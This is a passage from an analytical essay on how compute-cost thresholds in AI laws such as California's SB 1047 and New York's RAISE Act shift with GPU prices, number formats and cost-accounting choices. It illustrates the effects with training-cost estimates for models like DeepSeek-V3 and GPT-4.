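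In 2022, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought a doubling time below two years was implausible given their data. The newer estimate is below two years, although its interval runs from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Part of the difference comes from the method. The 2022 study measured 32-bit arithmetic, which modern AI training mostly avoids, and weighted every GPU equally regardless of how many were sold. Rahman notes in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that special number formats and tensor cores, which are circuits built for the calculations in AI models, brought gains on top of the ordinary trend that a 32-bit measure leaves out.

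The period also matters, because a three-year window that begins with the H100's arrival and ends with Blackwell at four-fifths of spending mostly captures one big change of generation. A figure for whole computing clusters fits the slower trend. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar rose by about a third a year.

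Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline figures, gives 49% a year, while its overview of AI chips describes Blackwell as continuing the 2.5-year pattern, which is about a third a year. The higher figure better describes 2023 to 2025, but a longer record supports using a third a year as the forecast for a law meant to last a decade.

### The drift with and without inflation

If the price of compute falls as fast as price-performance rises, the compute equivalent of a fixed dollar threshold grows by 45% a year, the nominal rate. If the law raises the threshold with inflation, the compute equivalent grows by 49% a year, because the threshold rises each year and each dollar buys more operations.

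| Years | Operations bought by a fixed $100 million | Operations bought by $100 million adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.45 times | 1.49 times |
| 2 | 2.10 times | 2.22 times |
| 3 | 3.05 times | 3.31 times |

The gap between the two rates implies inflation of about 2.8% a year, which would raise a $100 million threshold to $108.5 million after three years. If the limit started at 7.1 × 10^25 operations, the figure for an H100 at $2 an hour, it would reach 2.2 × 10^26 without the inflation adjustment and 2.3 × 10^26 with it. An inflation clause like SB 1047's therefore adds very little to the increase from better hardware. The uncertainty in the hardware trend is far larger than the clause's effect. At the two ends of Epoch AI's interval, an inflation-adjusted threshold would buy 2.5 or 4.6 times as much computing after three years.

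The timing of the threshold also matters more than inflation does. Wiener put the $100 million figure into his bill in June 2024, after a year in which chip prices had barely changed. Over the next eighteen months, performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold.

### Adjusting by the price of computing instead

A legislature that disliked the drift could tie the dollar figure to the price of compute. Let T₀ be the original dollar figure, p₀ the price of compute when the law passes and p the price at some later date. The adjusted figure is

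T = T₀ × p / p₀

and the compute equivalent is T / p = T₀ / p₀. The later price has dropped out, so the number of operations never changes. At 45% a year, the $100 million would shrink to $69 million after one year and $33 million after three, and the law would gradually reach developers with much smaller budgets.

The cost test would have become an operations limit again, but with an extra calculation. In a law that required both tests, as SB 1047 did, the cost test might have no effect. If computing cost more than $1 per 10^18 operations when the law passed, the adjusted dollar figure would always buy fewer than 10^26 operations, so the 10^26 limit would alone determine which models the law covered.

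Correcting AI spending for inflation is also difficult in practice. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* explains that the organization's staff debated at some length how to do it. A price index for the specific goods that AI companies buy would have shown how much the companies got for their money, but no comprehensive index existed. The staff used American consumer prices, which show what else the same money could have bought. In an earlier comparison of chips, Epoch AI used a producer price index for the data industry and included the cost of the server around each chip.

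### Why chip prices are not rents

The drift calculation above uses purchase prices, but SB 1047 valued computing at average cloud rental prices when training began. Converting a purchase price into a number of operations also requires assuming how long the chip will last. *GATE* (2025), a paper that models the economics of AI, puts an H100 at about 10^15 operations a second and $40,000. At that price, $100 million buys 2,500 chips. If they run at 40% of the quoted speed, they perform about 3.2 × 10^25 operations in one year and 1.3 × 10^26 in four.

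A rental price reflects the chip's working life and the cost of everything around the chip, whereas Epoch AI's study uses only the price of the chip or the module that holds it. The rental price also depends on demand for the chip that month.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, publishes H100 rental prices by date. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one series, which combines prices from large clouds, smaller AI-focused clouds and online marketplaces, giving the most weight to the large clouds. The same page gives a price range for one-year contracts, in which buyers usually pay a quarter of the money in advance. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the firm surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers each month and uses the middle half of the prices as the range.

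The next table uses the midpoint of the one-year range and converts both series into operations, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization.

| Period | One-year contract, per hour | What $100 million buys | Composite index, per hour | What $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | 4.7 × 10^25 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | 4.8 × 10^25 | $6.62 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
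| Q2 2024 | $2.35 | 6.1 × 10^25 | $4.77 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Q4 2024 | $2.00 | 7.1 × 10^25 | $3.91 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Q2 2025 | $1.95 | 7.3 × 10^25 | $3.34 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | 8.4 × 10^25 | $2.84 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| December 2025 | $1.73 | 8.3 × 10^25 | $2.81 | 5.1 × 10^25 |

From the second half of 2023 to December 2025, the amount of computing that $100 million could buy grew by about 28% a year at contract rents and 47% a year at the composite price. The second figure is close to Epoch AI's 45% only by coincidence, because Epoch AI measured buyers moving to better chips, while the rents are for the same chip throughout. The H100's purchase price fell by only 13% between 2023 and 2025, while its rent fell by 42% or 58%, depending on the series.

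Supply and demand explain much of this. Before late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies had far more unrented chips and competed to rent them out. H100 rents stopped falling in late 2025 as demand for running AI models grew. Most people in the market had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived, since these did the same work for much less. Rental prices can therefore stay flat while the hardware on sale improves, which a drift calculation based on chip prices would not capture.

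Older chips also stay in use for years. For designs since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A developer planning a run in 2025 might well have rented H100s, in which case its $100 million would have bought much less computing than Epoch AI's average for new purchases suggests.

It is hard to say which series comes closer to the "average market prices" in SB 1047. The composite sounds more like an average of the market, but SemiAnalysis says that most GPU rentals run for six months or longer at privately negotiated prices, and that buyers may not pay the posted ones. No developer training a model with 10^26 operations would choose to rent the chips by the hour at the list price. A developer could defend either number, and in late 2023 one was more than twice the other.

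A third index falls in between. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, an article on a data-center company's blog, quotes Silicon Data's H100 index at $3.06 an hour in September 2024 and $2.36 in June 2025. At those prices, $100 million buys 4.7 × 10^25 and 6.0 × 10^25 operations, respectively. The ambiguity persisted. In *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on cheaper AI training, the average list price at three large clouds is 3.5 times the average for spare capacity.

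### Did 10^26 operations fall below $100 million?

When the cost test entered the bill in June 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million within the year, and he called the operations limit effectively irrelevant. The H100 rental prices provide a way to check his price forecast.

| Cost of 10^26 operations on H100s | Q2 2024 | Q4 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
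| 16-bit, one-year contract | $165 million | $140 million | $121 million |
| 16-bit, composite index | $335 million | $275 million | $197 million |
| 8-bit, one-year contract | $82 million | $70 million | $61 million |
| 8-bit, composite index | $167 million | $137 million | $99 million |

For 16-bit training on H100s, he was wrong about 2024 and would still have been wrong at the end of 2025. Even at $1.45 an hour, the bottom of the one-year range in October 2025, 10^26 operations cost $102 million at 40% utilization. To bring the cost below $100 million, a developer would have needed a utilization of about 41% at that rent, or 48% at the midpoint of $1.70. At 40%, any of these runs above 10^26 operations would also have cost more than $100 million throughout 2024 and 2025, so the dollar threshold would not have changed which ones SB 1047 covered.

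For 8-bit training at contract rents, the cost had fallen just below $100 million by the first quarter of 2024, before the bill contained a dollar figure. At the composite price, it didn't fall below $100 million until July 2025. Clark's estimate, which Mowshowitz relied on, was lower partly because Clark assumed a rent of $2 an hour in March 2024, when the middle half of one-year contracts cost $2.50 to $3.10. At the midpoint of that range, his 8-bit run costs about $97 million instead of $69 million.

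The prediction is more accurate for Nvidia's next generation of chips, which Clark expected to make computing much cheaper. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is rated at about 2,250 × 10^12 16-bit operations a second, so its break-even rent at 40% utilization is $3.24 an hour. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the technology market, quotes a B200 rental index at $2.31 in early March 2026. At that price, 10^26 operations cost $71 million in 16-bit arithmetic. The crossing Mowshowitz predicted happened for developers who could get the new chips, though probably later than he expected.

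### Number formats

The 16-bit and 8-bit rows differ because SB 1047 referred to "integer or floating-point operations" without mentioning precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counted as much as multiplying two 16-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI, halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. At the same rent and utilization, this also doubles the operations per dollar.

Epoch AI's study of chip sales removes this effect by multiplying speed by bit width. For the H100,

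989 × 10^12 operations a second × 16 bits = 1.58 × 10^16 bit-operations a second

1,979 × 10^12 operations a second × 8 bits = 1.58 × 10^16 bit-operations a second

and the two formats come out equal. That is sensible for comparing chips, since a less precise operation does less work. But it means that the 45% leaves out one way in which the legal limit can move. If developers switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic during the same three years, $100 million would buy 6.1 times as many operations at the end as at the start, instead of 3.05 times. Going on to 4-bit arithmetic, on chips that support it, could double the figure once more.

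Real runs gain somewhat less, because developers usually keep the more sensitive calculations in a more precise format. The gains also can't continue for long, because common AI formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. A change of format therefore raises the amount of computing $100 million buys in a single jump, while better hardware can keep raising it for years.

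Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can take a model out of a law's coverage. Suppose a law covers a model only if its training uses more than 10^26 operations and costs more than $100 million. At the contract rent of December 2025, a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations on H100s costs $182 million in 16-bit arithmetic but $91 million in 8-bit. The law would therefore cover only the 16-bit run, even if the 8-bit run produced an equally capable model.

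## Early 2025: disputes over what a training run costs

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 and put the cost of training it at about $5.6 million. Over the following months other people gave figures dozens of times larger. The figures differed mainly because the two sides counted different costs, and chip rental prices explain very little of the gap. A legislature that writes a cost test has to decide which costs to count.

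### Renting, wearing out or buying the same chips

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) priced large training runs in several ways. The simplest was rental value, the number of chip-hours times a cloud price. They normally used the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes they obtained suggested that developers can negotiate well below the list price.

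A developer that owns its chips still has them when the run ends, but they are worth less, mainly because better ones have come out. The amortized cost is this loss of value plus the electricity. For the hardware,

V = P / 10^(0.14 × t)

amortized cost ≈ V × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

where P is the purchase price per chip, including its share of the server and the network, t the number of years between the chip's arrival on the market and the start of the run, and V what the chip is worth by then. There are 8,760 hours in a year. The 0.14 comes from the long-run growth of price-performance and means that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year (0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10).

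An A100, for example, sold for $15,000 in 2020. The paper's allowances for the server and network raise the cost to about $30,600. Two years later, the chip and this equipment are worth $16,100, and each hour of training reduces that value by 59 cents, not counting electricity.

The third option is to count the full purchase price of the cluster, which is ten to a hundred times the amortized cost. This figure shows how much money a developer needs to get started, but it includes the whole cost of machines that will later train other models.

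These methods cover only the computing for the final run. For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments, failed attempts and research staff. They assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, with a median of 2.2. Staff costs, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total. These estimates still exclude the cost of buildings and of acquiring training data.

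### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

The rental values in the next table are Epoch AI's estimates, published in Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2024*. The other values come from Cottier and colleagues, except for the row that includes staff, which is calculated from their finding that hardware made up 47% to 64% of development costs.

| What the estimate counts | OpenAI's GPT-4 | Google's Gemini Ultra |
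|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortized hardware and electricity | $40 million | $30 million |
| Final run, rental value | $78 million | $191 million |
| Amortized hardware for the final run and experiments | $90 million | – |
| The same with staff and electricity | $140–190 million | – |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | – |

GPT-4 can therefore fall on either side of a $100 million threshold without any disagreement about how its developer trained it.

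The choice of method also changes which model looks more expensive. Rental value was about twice the amortized cost on average and for GPT-4, but more than six times the amortized cost for Gemini Ultra. Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs, which it doesn't sell, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that each one costs Google only about $5,000. Anyone renting TPUs pays Google's cloud price. A cost test based on rental value would put Gemini Ultra well over $100 million and GPT-4 under it, while one based on amortized cost would put both under.

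These estimates are rough. For models trained on GPUs, the paper's 90% interval for amortized cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the central figure, so the range for GPT-4, estimated at $40 million, is $12 million to $160 million. The interval for TPUs is wider. There are few real bills to check the estimates against. One is for OPT-175B, a Meta model whose training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gives $1.5 million for that model and the amortized method gives $0.7 million. This one case gives no reason to think that rental values are wildly inflated.

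The methods give much closer results for growth. Cottier and colleagues looked at 41 models published between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The models' amortized cost grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental values and purchase costs both grew about 2.5-fold a year. (*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary of the paper's first version, gives slightly different numbers, including 2.6-fold for rental values.) Leaving out the models trained on TPUs, whose costs are the least certain, raises the amortized rate to about threefold. All these rates are well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 1.6-fold for the largest systems.

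Costs growing 2.4-fold a year double in about nine months, so a twofold disagreement over accounting shifts when the largest run reaches a given dollar figure by about nine months. This matters less than it first appears for a law meant to cover only the biggest runs, but a good deal more to a developer whose run is close to the threshold.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The first four rows below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The others come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and cover R1, a later model that works through a problem at length before answering.

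| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3: total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, a trial version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data to fine-tune R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
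| R1: total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

(Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge mass of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers.)

DeepSeek disclosed in the same paragraph of its report that the V3 total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one part of a design to see what difference it makes. The $2 was also an assumption, and DeepSeek did not claim to have paid it.

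The number of hours is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per GPU-hour, a little less than an H100 performs in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts a similar total from the model's size, 2.5 million GPU-hours, but estimates the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. Neither calculation can show whether DeepSeek made earlier runs that it didn't report.

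As the figure spread, people tended to drop its qualifications. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost one-fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would mean those models cost about $280 million each. A like-for-like comparison gives a smaller gap. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, about eleven times as many as V3, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour.

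The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that other people's estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Including more expenses can easily produce such figures. Cottier and colleagues' multiplier for experiments raises the $5.6 million for the final run to between $7 million and $22 million. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and if each cost as much as an H100 did in 2023, about $30,000, buying them with servers and networking would have cost about $124 million. Salaries and any other clusters would add to that. An estimate of $200 million for building up the capacity to make V3 can therefore be consistent with $5.6 million for the final run.

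Part of the dispute was about facts, though. American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the United States banned their export to China, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. If the officials were right, DeepSeek's total budget was larger than it disclosed, but that would not by itself change the number of hours in V3's final run.

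V3 falls far below a $100 million threshold based on the final training run, whose rental value was one-eighteenth of that amount. An H800 would have had to rent for about $36 an hour for the run to reach the threshold. DeepSeek nevertheless claimed that V3 performed about as well as leading closed models such as GPT-4o. For anyone who wants a law to cover models of that ability, V3's low cost is a stronger objection to the test than any dispute over how to count costs.

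### The $294,000 for R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account of R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* in September 2025. Its supplement lists a training cost of $294,000. Reinforcement learning here means that the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek started from the pre-trained version of V3, so the $294,000 covers only the added work. Including V3's pre-training and long-text training, R1 cost about $5.9 million at the same rental price.

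News coverage often compared the smaller number with the full cost of other models. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* contrasts it with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's 2023 remark that training his company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. More careful work can contain the same kind of mismatch. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists V3 at $5.576 million and another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, at $0.53 million. The second figure is labeled as covering only reinforcement learning, which took three weeks on 512 chips. Before that, MiniMax had continued pre-training an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens.

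DeepSeek also counted different costs for its two models. R1's total includes the trial version and the creation of training data, but omits preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100s. V3's total omits all research. V3's post-training used knowledge distillation from a model in the R1 series, which gave V3 some of that model's way of reasoning. The $10,000 for post-training doesn't include the cost of training the R1-series model.

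### What a market price settles, and what it leaves to the developer

SB 1047's formula is essentially DeepSeek's method, with a market average in place of the assumed $2.

Under a rule that values chips at their rental price, a developer can't lower its counted training cost by getting chips cheaply. Google would have to count its TPUs at what customers pay to rent them, which raises the figure for Gemini Ultra from $30 million to $191 million. An owner could halve the hardware cost it charges to each run by spreading the price of its chips over six years instead of three, but this wouldn't change their rental value. The rule leaves open which rental quotation to use and which hours to count, and the hours are harder to check.

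An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice of hours, which SB 1047 left to the developer:

| What the developer counts | Rental value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | $80 million | $80 million |
| Reinforcement learning | $12 million | $92 million |
| Generating synthetic training data | $10 million | $102 million |
| An earlier attempt that failed | $15 million | $117 million |
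| Smaller experiments | $100 million | $217 million |

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so a developer would have trouble arguing that it isn't training. Synthetic data, which is text that an existing model writes for a new one to learn from, is harder to classify because running a finished model to produce text isn't training in the ordinary sense. DeepSeek includes the creation of data in R1's total, while *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts pre-training and post-training but leaves synthetic data outside the final run. In the example, whether the law applies depends on whether the developer counts synthetic data as training.

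Counting reinforcement learning affects a cost threshold more than a limit on operations, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which uses less of the chips' capacity than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and lower values in their appendix. At 10% utilization, an H100 rented for $2 an hour costs $5.60 per 10^18 operations, four times as much as at 40%. A reinforcement learning stage that adds 5% to a run's operations could therefore add 20% to its cost.

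A developer could also train a model in two stages and name each result separately, as DeepSeek did with V3 and R1. The natural reading of SB 1047 is that the later model's cost includes both stages, since both went into training it. But a company that reported only the second stage's computing hours could cite many published cost figures that also leave out earlier training.

### How much spending the final run leaves out

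Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024. OpenAI rented almost all of its computing that year, so its spending already reflects rental prices. Press reports listed $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research computing, a cost the company was spreading over several years. Epoch AI takes the second figure to mean that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on research computing in 2024, which brings the total for research and development to $5 billion. The final training runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost roughly $500 million, which Denain and Wu put at 9.6% of that total.

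About nine-tenths of the money therefore went to things that a test of the final run doesn't count, such as trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The underlying figures are uncertain. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and outsiders don't know how the company separates training from research. Epoch AI also had to guess the cost of the largest run, GPT-4.5, by assuming a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. But even if the final runs cost twice the estimate, four-fifths of the spending would still have gone to other things.

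Two Chinese developers provide firmer evidence on total spending, which they disclosed when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development computing in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs for all of each company's models took 22.6% of MiniMax's spending (about $32 million) and 12.3% of Z.ai's (about $27 million). A $100 million threshold would have covered both companies if it counted all research computing, but no single model from either could have come near it if only the final run counted.

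These shares are much lower than those in Cottier and colleagues, whose multiplier of 1.2 to 4 implies that the final run takes 25% to 83% of the computing. But the multiplier covers the development of one model and rests on older cases such as GPT-3 and OPT-175B, whereas the newer estimates include everything a company's researchers ran. If DeepSeek's final run made up the same share of its research computing as OpenAI's final runs did, its $5.6 million cost would imply a total of about $58 million for research computing.

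There are still good reasons for a law to count only the cost of the final run. One experiment may inform five later models, or none, so counting experiments would require someone to decide how to divide up their cost. That would bring back the creative accounting that a market price is supposed to remove. A developer would also have to add up the cost of years of research before it knew whether it had any duties under the law.

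Whether this simplicity is a drawback depends on the purpose of the law. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works from the leading companies can skip much of the exploration and repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. A test based on the final run would treat the competitor and the leading companies alike, which is right if the concern is the model. But if the legislature wants to single out developers with a great deal of money, the test would measure only a small and variable part of what they spend.

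The computing used for a final training run can fall while the total used to develop the model rises. OpenAI spent less computing on GPT-5's final run than on GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, although developing GPT-5 probably took more computing in total. The company's projected spending on research and development computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

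## 2025 to 2026: New York's compute-cost test and its repeal

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on June 12, 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The act measured a model's cost in the narrowest way, by counting only the final training run. It used SB 1047's two main figures, 10^26 operations and $100 million, and added a running total of costs for each developer and a separate cost test for small models made from large ones.

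Whether a company counted as a "large developer" depended partly on the price of computing. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol and publish it with sensitive parts removed. It had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and it could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that killed 100 people.

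### The definitions that passed

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines compute cost as the cost of the computing used in a model's final training run, priced at the "average published market prices" for American cloud computing when training starts. The person training the model makes this assessment, which must be reasonable.

A model could then count as a frontier model in either of two ways:

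- its training used more than 10^26 operations and had a compute cost above $100 million, or
- a developer produced it by knowledge distillation from a model that met both of those conditions, at a compute cost above $5 million.

Knowledge distillation here means any supervised learning technique (training on examples with known answers) that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A large developer is a person or company that has trained at least one frontier model and has spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Universities are exempt when they do academic research.

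SB 1047 had let developers average market prices but didn't specify which prices to use. New York's act used published prices, which outsiders can look up, though buyers may pay less. It also counted only the final training run, which settled some disputes about what to include. In the earlier invented example of a developer with $217 million of possible costs, this excludes the failed attempt and the smaller experiments. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data could still be disputed because the act didn't define a final training run. In that example, the cost is $80 million without them and $102 million with them.

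The operations limit, by contrast, applies to all the operations used to train the model, so a developer might have to count an earlier stage of training toward that limit but not toward the cost limit.

None of the dollar figures rises with inflation, and the act gave no agency the power to change them or the 10^26 limit. If prices rose 3% a year, $100 million would be worth about $86 million in 2025 dollars after five years. Inflation therefore makes the test slightly stricter over time, but better hardware loosens it much faster.

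### Which account of the developer test is right

Summaries of the developer test disagree about how the $5 million figure applies. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a law firm's note, matches the statute. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), another firm's alert, lists $5 million of spending on distillation among the criteria for a large developer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, quotes the final wording, but some of his readers replied with a version in which a large developer must have trained a single frontier model costing over $5 million.

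Those readers were quoting the New York State Senate's first print of the bill, dated March 27, 2025. They worked out that the full-text link on the Senate's website led to that print. Open States, which tracks state bills, lists amended prints on June 3 and June 9, and both houses passed the June 9 print.

| | First print, March 2025 | Text passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing counted | Training a model | Final training run |
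| Prices | Average market prices | Average published market prices |
| Distilled model counts as a frontier model | At any cost | Above $5 million |
| Large developer | One frontier model costing over $5 million, and over $100 million in total | One frontier model, and over $100 million in total |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of the developer's total compute cost | $10 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of that total | $30 million |

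So the $5 million condition started in the definition of a developer and ended in the definition of a distilled model. (DWT's alert also lists a yearly independent audit, which the March print required and the June text doesn't.)

The move had a limited effect. In the March print, the condition could only matter for distilled models, since every other frontier model had already cost over $100 million. But a distilled model of any cost still counted toward the developer's total, so a company with one $6 million distillation and several hundred cheap ones could have reached $100 million. In the June text, distillations that cost $5 million or less don't count toward the total.

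### A single model near the limit

As in SB 1047, a new model was covered only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. One of Mowshowitz's readers remarked that a run costing $99 million would escape. This loophole gets easier to use as hardware gets cheaper.

A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization could have rented H100s on one-year contracts for about $1.95 an hour in the second quarter of 2025, when the legislature passed the bill. If the developer had waited until March 2026, it could have rented B200s at $2.31 an hour instead.

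| | H100s, Q2 2025 | B200s, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 84 million | 37 million |
| Cost of the run | $164 million | $86 million |
| What $100 million buys | 7.3 × 10^25 operations | 1.4 × 10^26 operations |
| Smallest run the test covers | 10^26 operations | 1.4 × 10^26 operations |
| Does the test cover this run? | Yes | No |

These are contract and index prices. The act's published prices might be higher, which would put the second run closer to the limit or over it.

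The act used the price of computing at the start of training, so a model kept its status permanently. If computing became cheaper a year later, the H100 model would still count as a $164 million model. The drift in the single-model test therefore affected only new runs.

### The developer's running total

Any developer that trained one $164 million model passed the $100 million total with that model alone. The total therefore adds nothing to the single-model test for developers that train large models from scratch. It could matter only for a company whose frontier models were all distilled.

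Once a developer's total passes $100 million, it stays above that amount. The definition refers to a person that "has trained" a frontier model and "has spent" the money, with no date after which old spending stops counting. Later price cuts don't reduce the total either, because each run is counted at the price that applied when it began.

Suppose a company distils three models a year at $6 million each. After five years its total is $90 million. The second model of the sixth year brings the total to $102 million, and the company becomes a large developer although its yearly spending hasn't changed. If only the last three years counted, its total would never exceed $54 million.

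The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from 2026, does have such a window. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, its "large" category requires $1 billion of spending on AI development over a rolling 36 months, along with $50 million in revenue, so a developer that cut its spending would eventually leave the category. The bill counts what a company actually paid or owed for AI development, including fine-tuning, security and evaluation (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), whereas New York's total includes only final runs at market prices.

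New York's duties applied only to a large developer's frontier models, so staying above the state's total was less of a burden than it sounds. Suppose the developer of the $164 million model trains a successor of the same size for $86 million. The successor isn't a frontier model, so the developer could release it without a safety protocol, but would still have to review the older model's protocol every year. If the developer spent $7 million distilling the older model, the distilled model would be covered too.

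A newcomer that trained its first model in the $86 million run would have no duties, even if it then spent $50 million distilling that model. The distillation clause applied only when the larger model had passed the $100 million test.

### Distilled models

The $5 million test is the part of the law most sensitive to the price of computing. The main test has a floor of 10^26 operations, but the threshold for distilled models is set only in dollars, so the amount of computing needed to reach it changes with the price.

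At the H100 price from the second quarter of 2025, $5 million buys 3.7 × 10^24 operations. At the B200 price, it buys 7.0 × 10^24. A distillation using 5 × 10^24 operations therefore costs $6.8 million at the H100 price, which is over the $5 million limit, and $3.6 million at the B200 price, which is under it. If the B200 price rose by a fifth, the distillation limit would fall from 7.0 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 operations. The main test's threshold would fall from 1.4 × 10^26 to about 1.2 × 10^26, and further price increases could not lower it below 10^26.

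These are large distillations. DeepSeek-V3's entire pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and a developer could have trained a model on that scale from scratch for $5 million in mid-2025. When the bill passed, Mowshowitz asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many distilled models would meet the definition. It answered that probably none would, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. That answer is a guess, but the arithmetic makes it believable.

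The count also depends on whether the larger model's work is part of the "final training run". Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula that takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, or about $1 million of computing at the H100 price. Now suppose a model with 400 billion parameters processes every one of those tokens, so that the smaller model can learn to imitate its predictions. Processing a token without learning from it takes about two operations per parameter, which gives

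2 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

and about $16 million at the same price. If the large model runs alongside the small one during training, its computing looks like part of the run, and the total is far above $5 million. If the developer generates the predictions months earlier and stores them, it could argue that the run cost $1 million.

The clause had other gaps. It covered only models distilled directly from one that met the main test, so a model distilled from a distilled model fell outside it. A model as large as its teacher was also excluded, because the definition required a smaller one. A developer working from someone else's model might not know whether that model had cost more than $100 million. The March print would have required large developers to report their total compute cost to the attorney general, but the June text dropped this requirement.

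### Could a small company come under the law?

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". Mowshowitz quotes the line and replies that none of the 9,000 would have had to do anything. The complaint sounds more plausible when applied to the distillation test than to the $100 million test, because a well-funded startup could afford to spend $5 million.

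A startup that spends $6 million distilling another company's model has produced a frontier model, but it isn't a large developer until its total spending on such models passes $100 million. That would take 17 models at $6 million each. Spending a few thousand dollars to fine-tune an existing model is far too little to count.

One of Mowshowitz's readers offered a harder case based on the March print. A hedge fund has spent $100 million on specialized models, at least one of which cost $5 million, and an intern then distils a very large Meta model for a couple of hundred dollars. Contrary to the reader's view, this would not have accidentally made the fund a large developer, even under the March wording, because both the $5 million and the $100 million had to be spent on frontier models. The fund's specialized models weren't frontier models, assuming none had passed 10^26 operations, and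 the intern's model cost far too little to meet either threshold.

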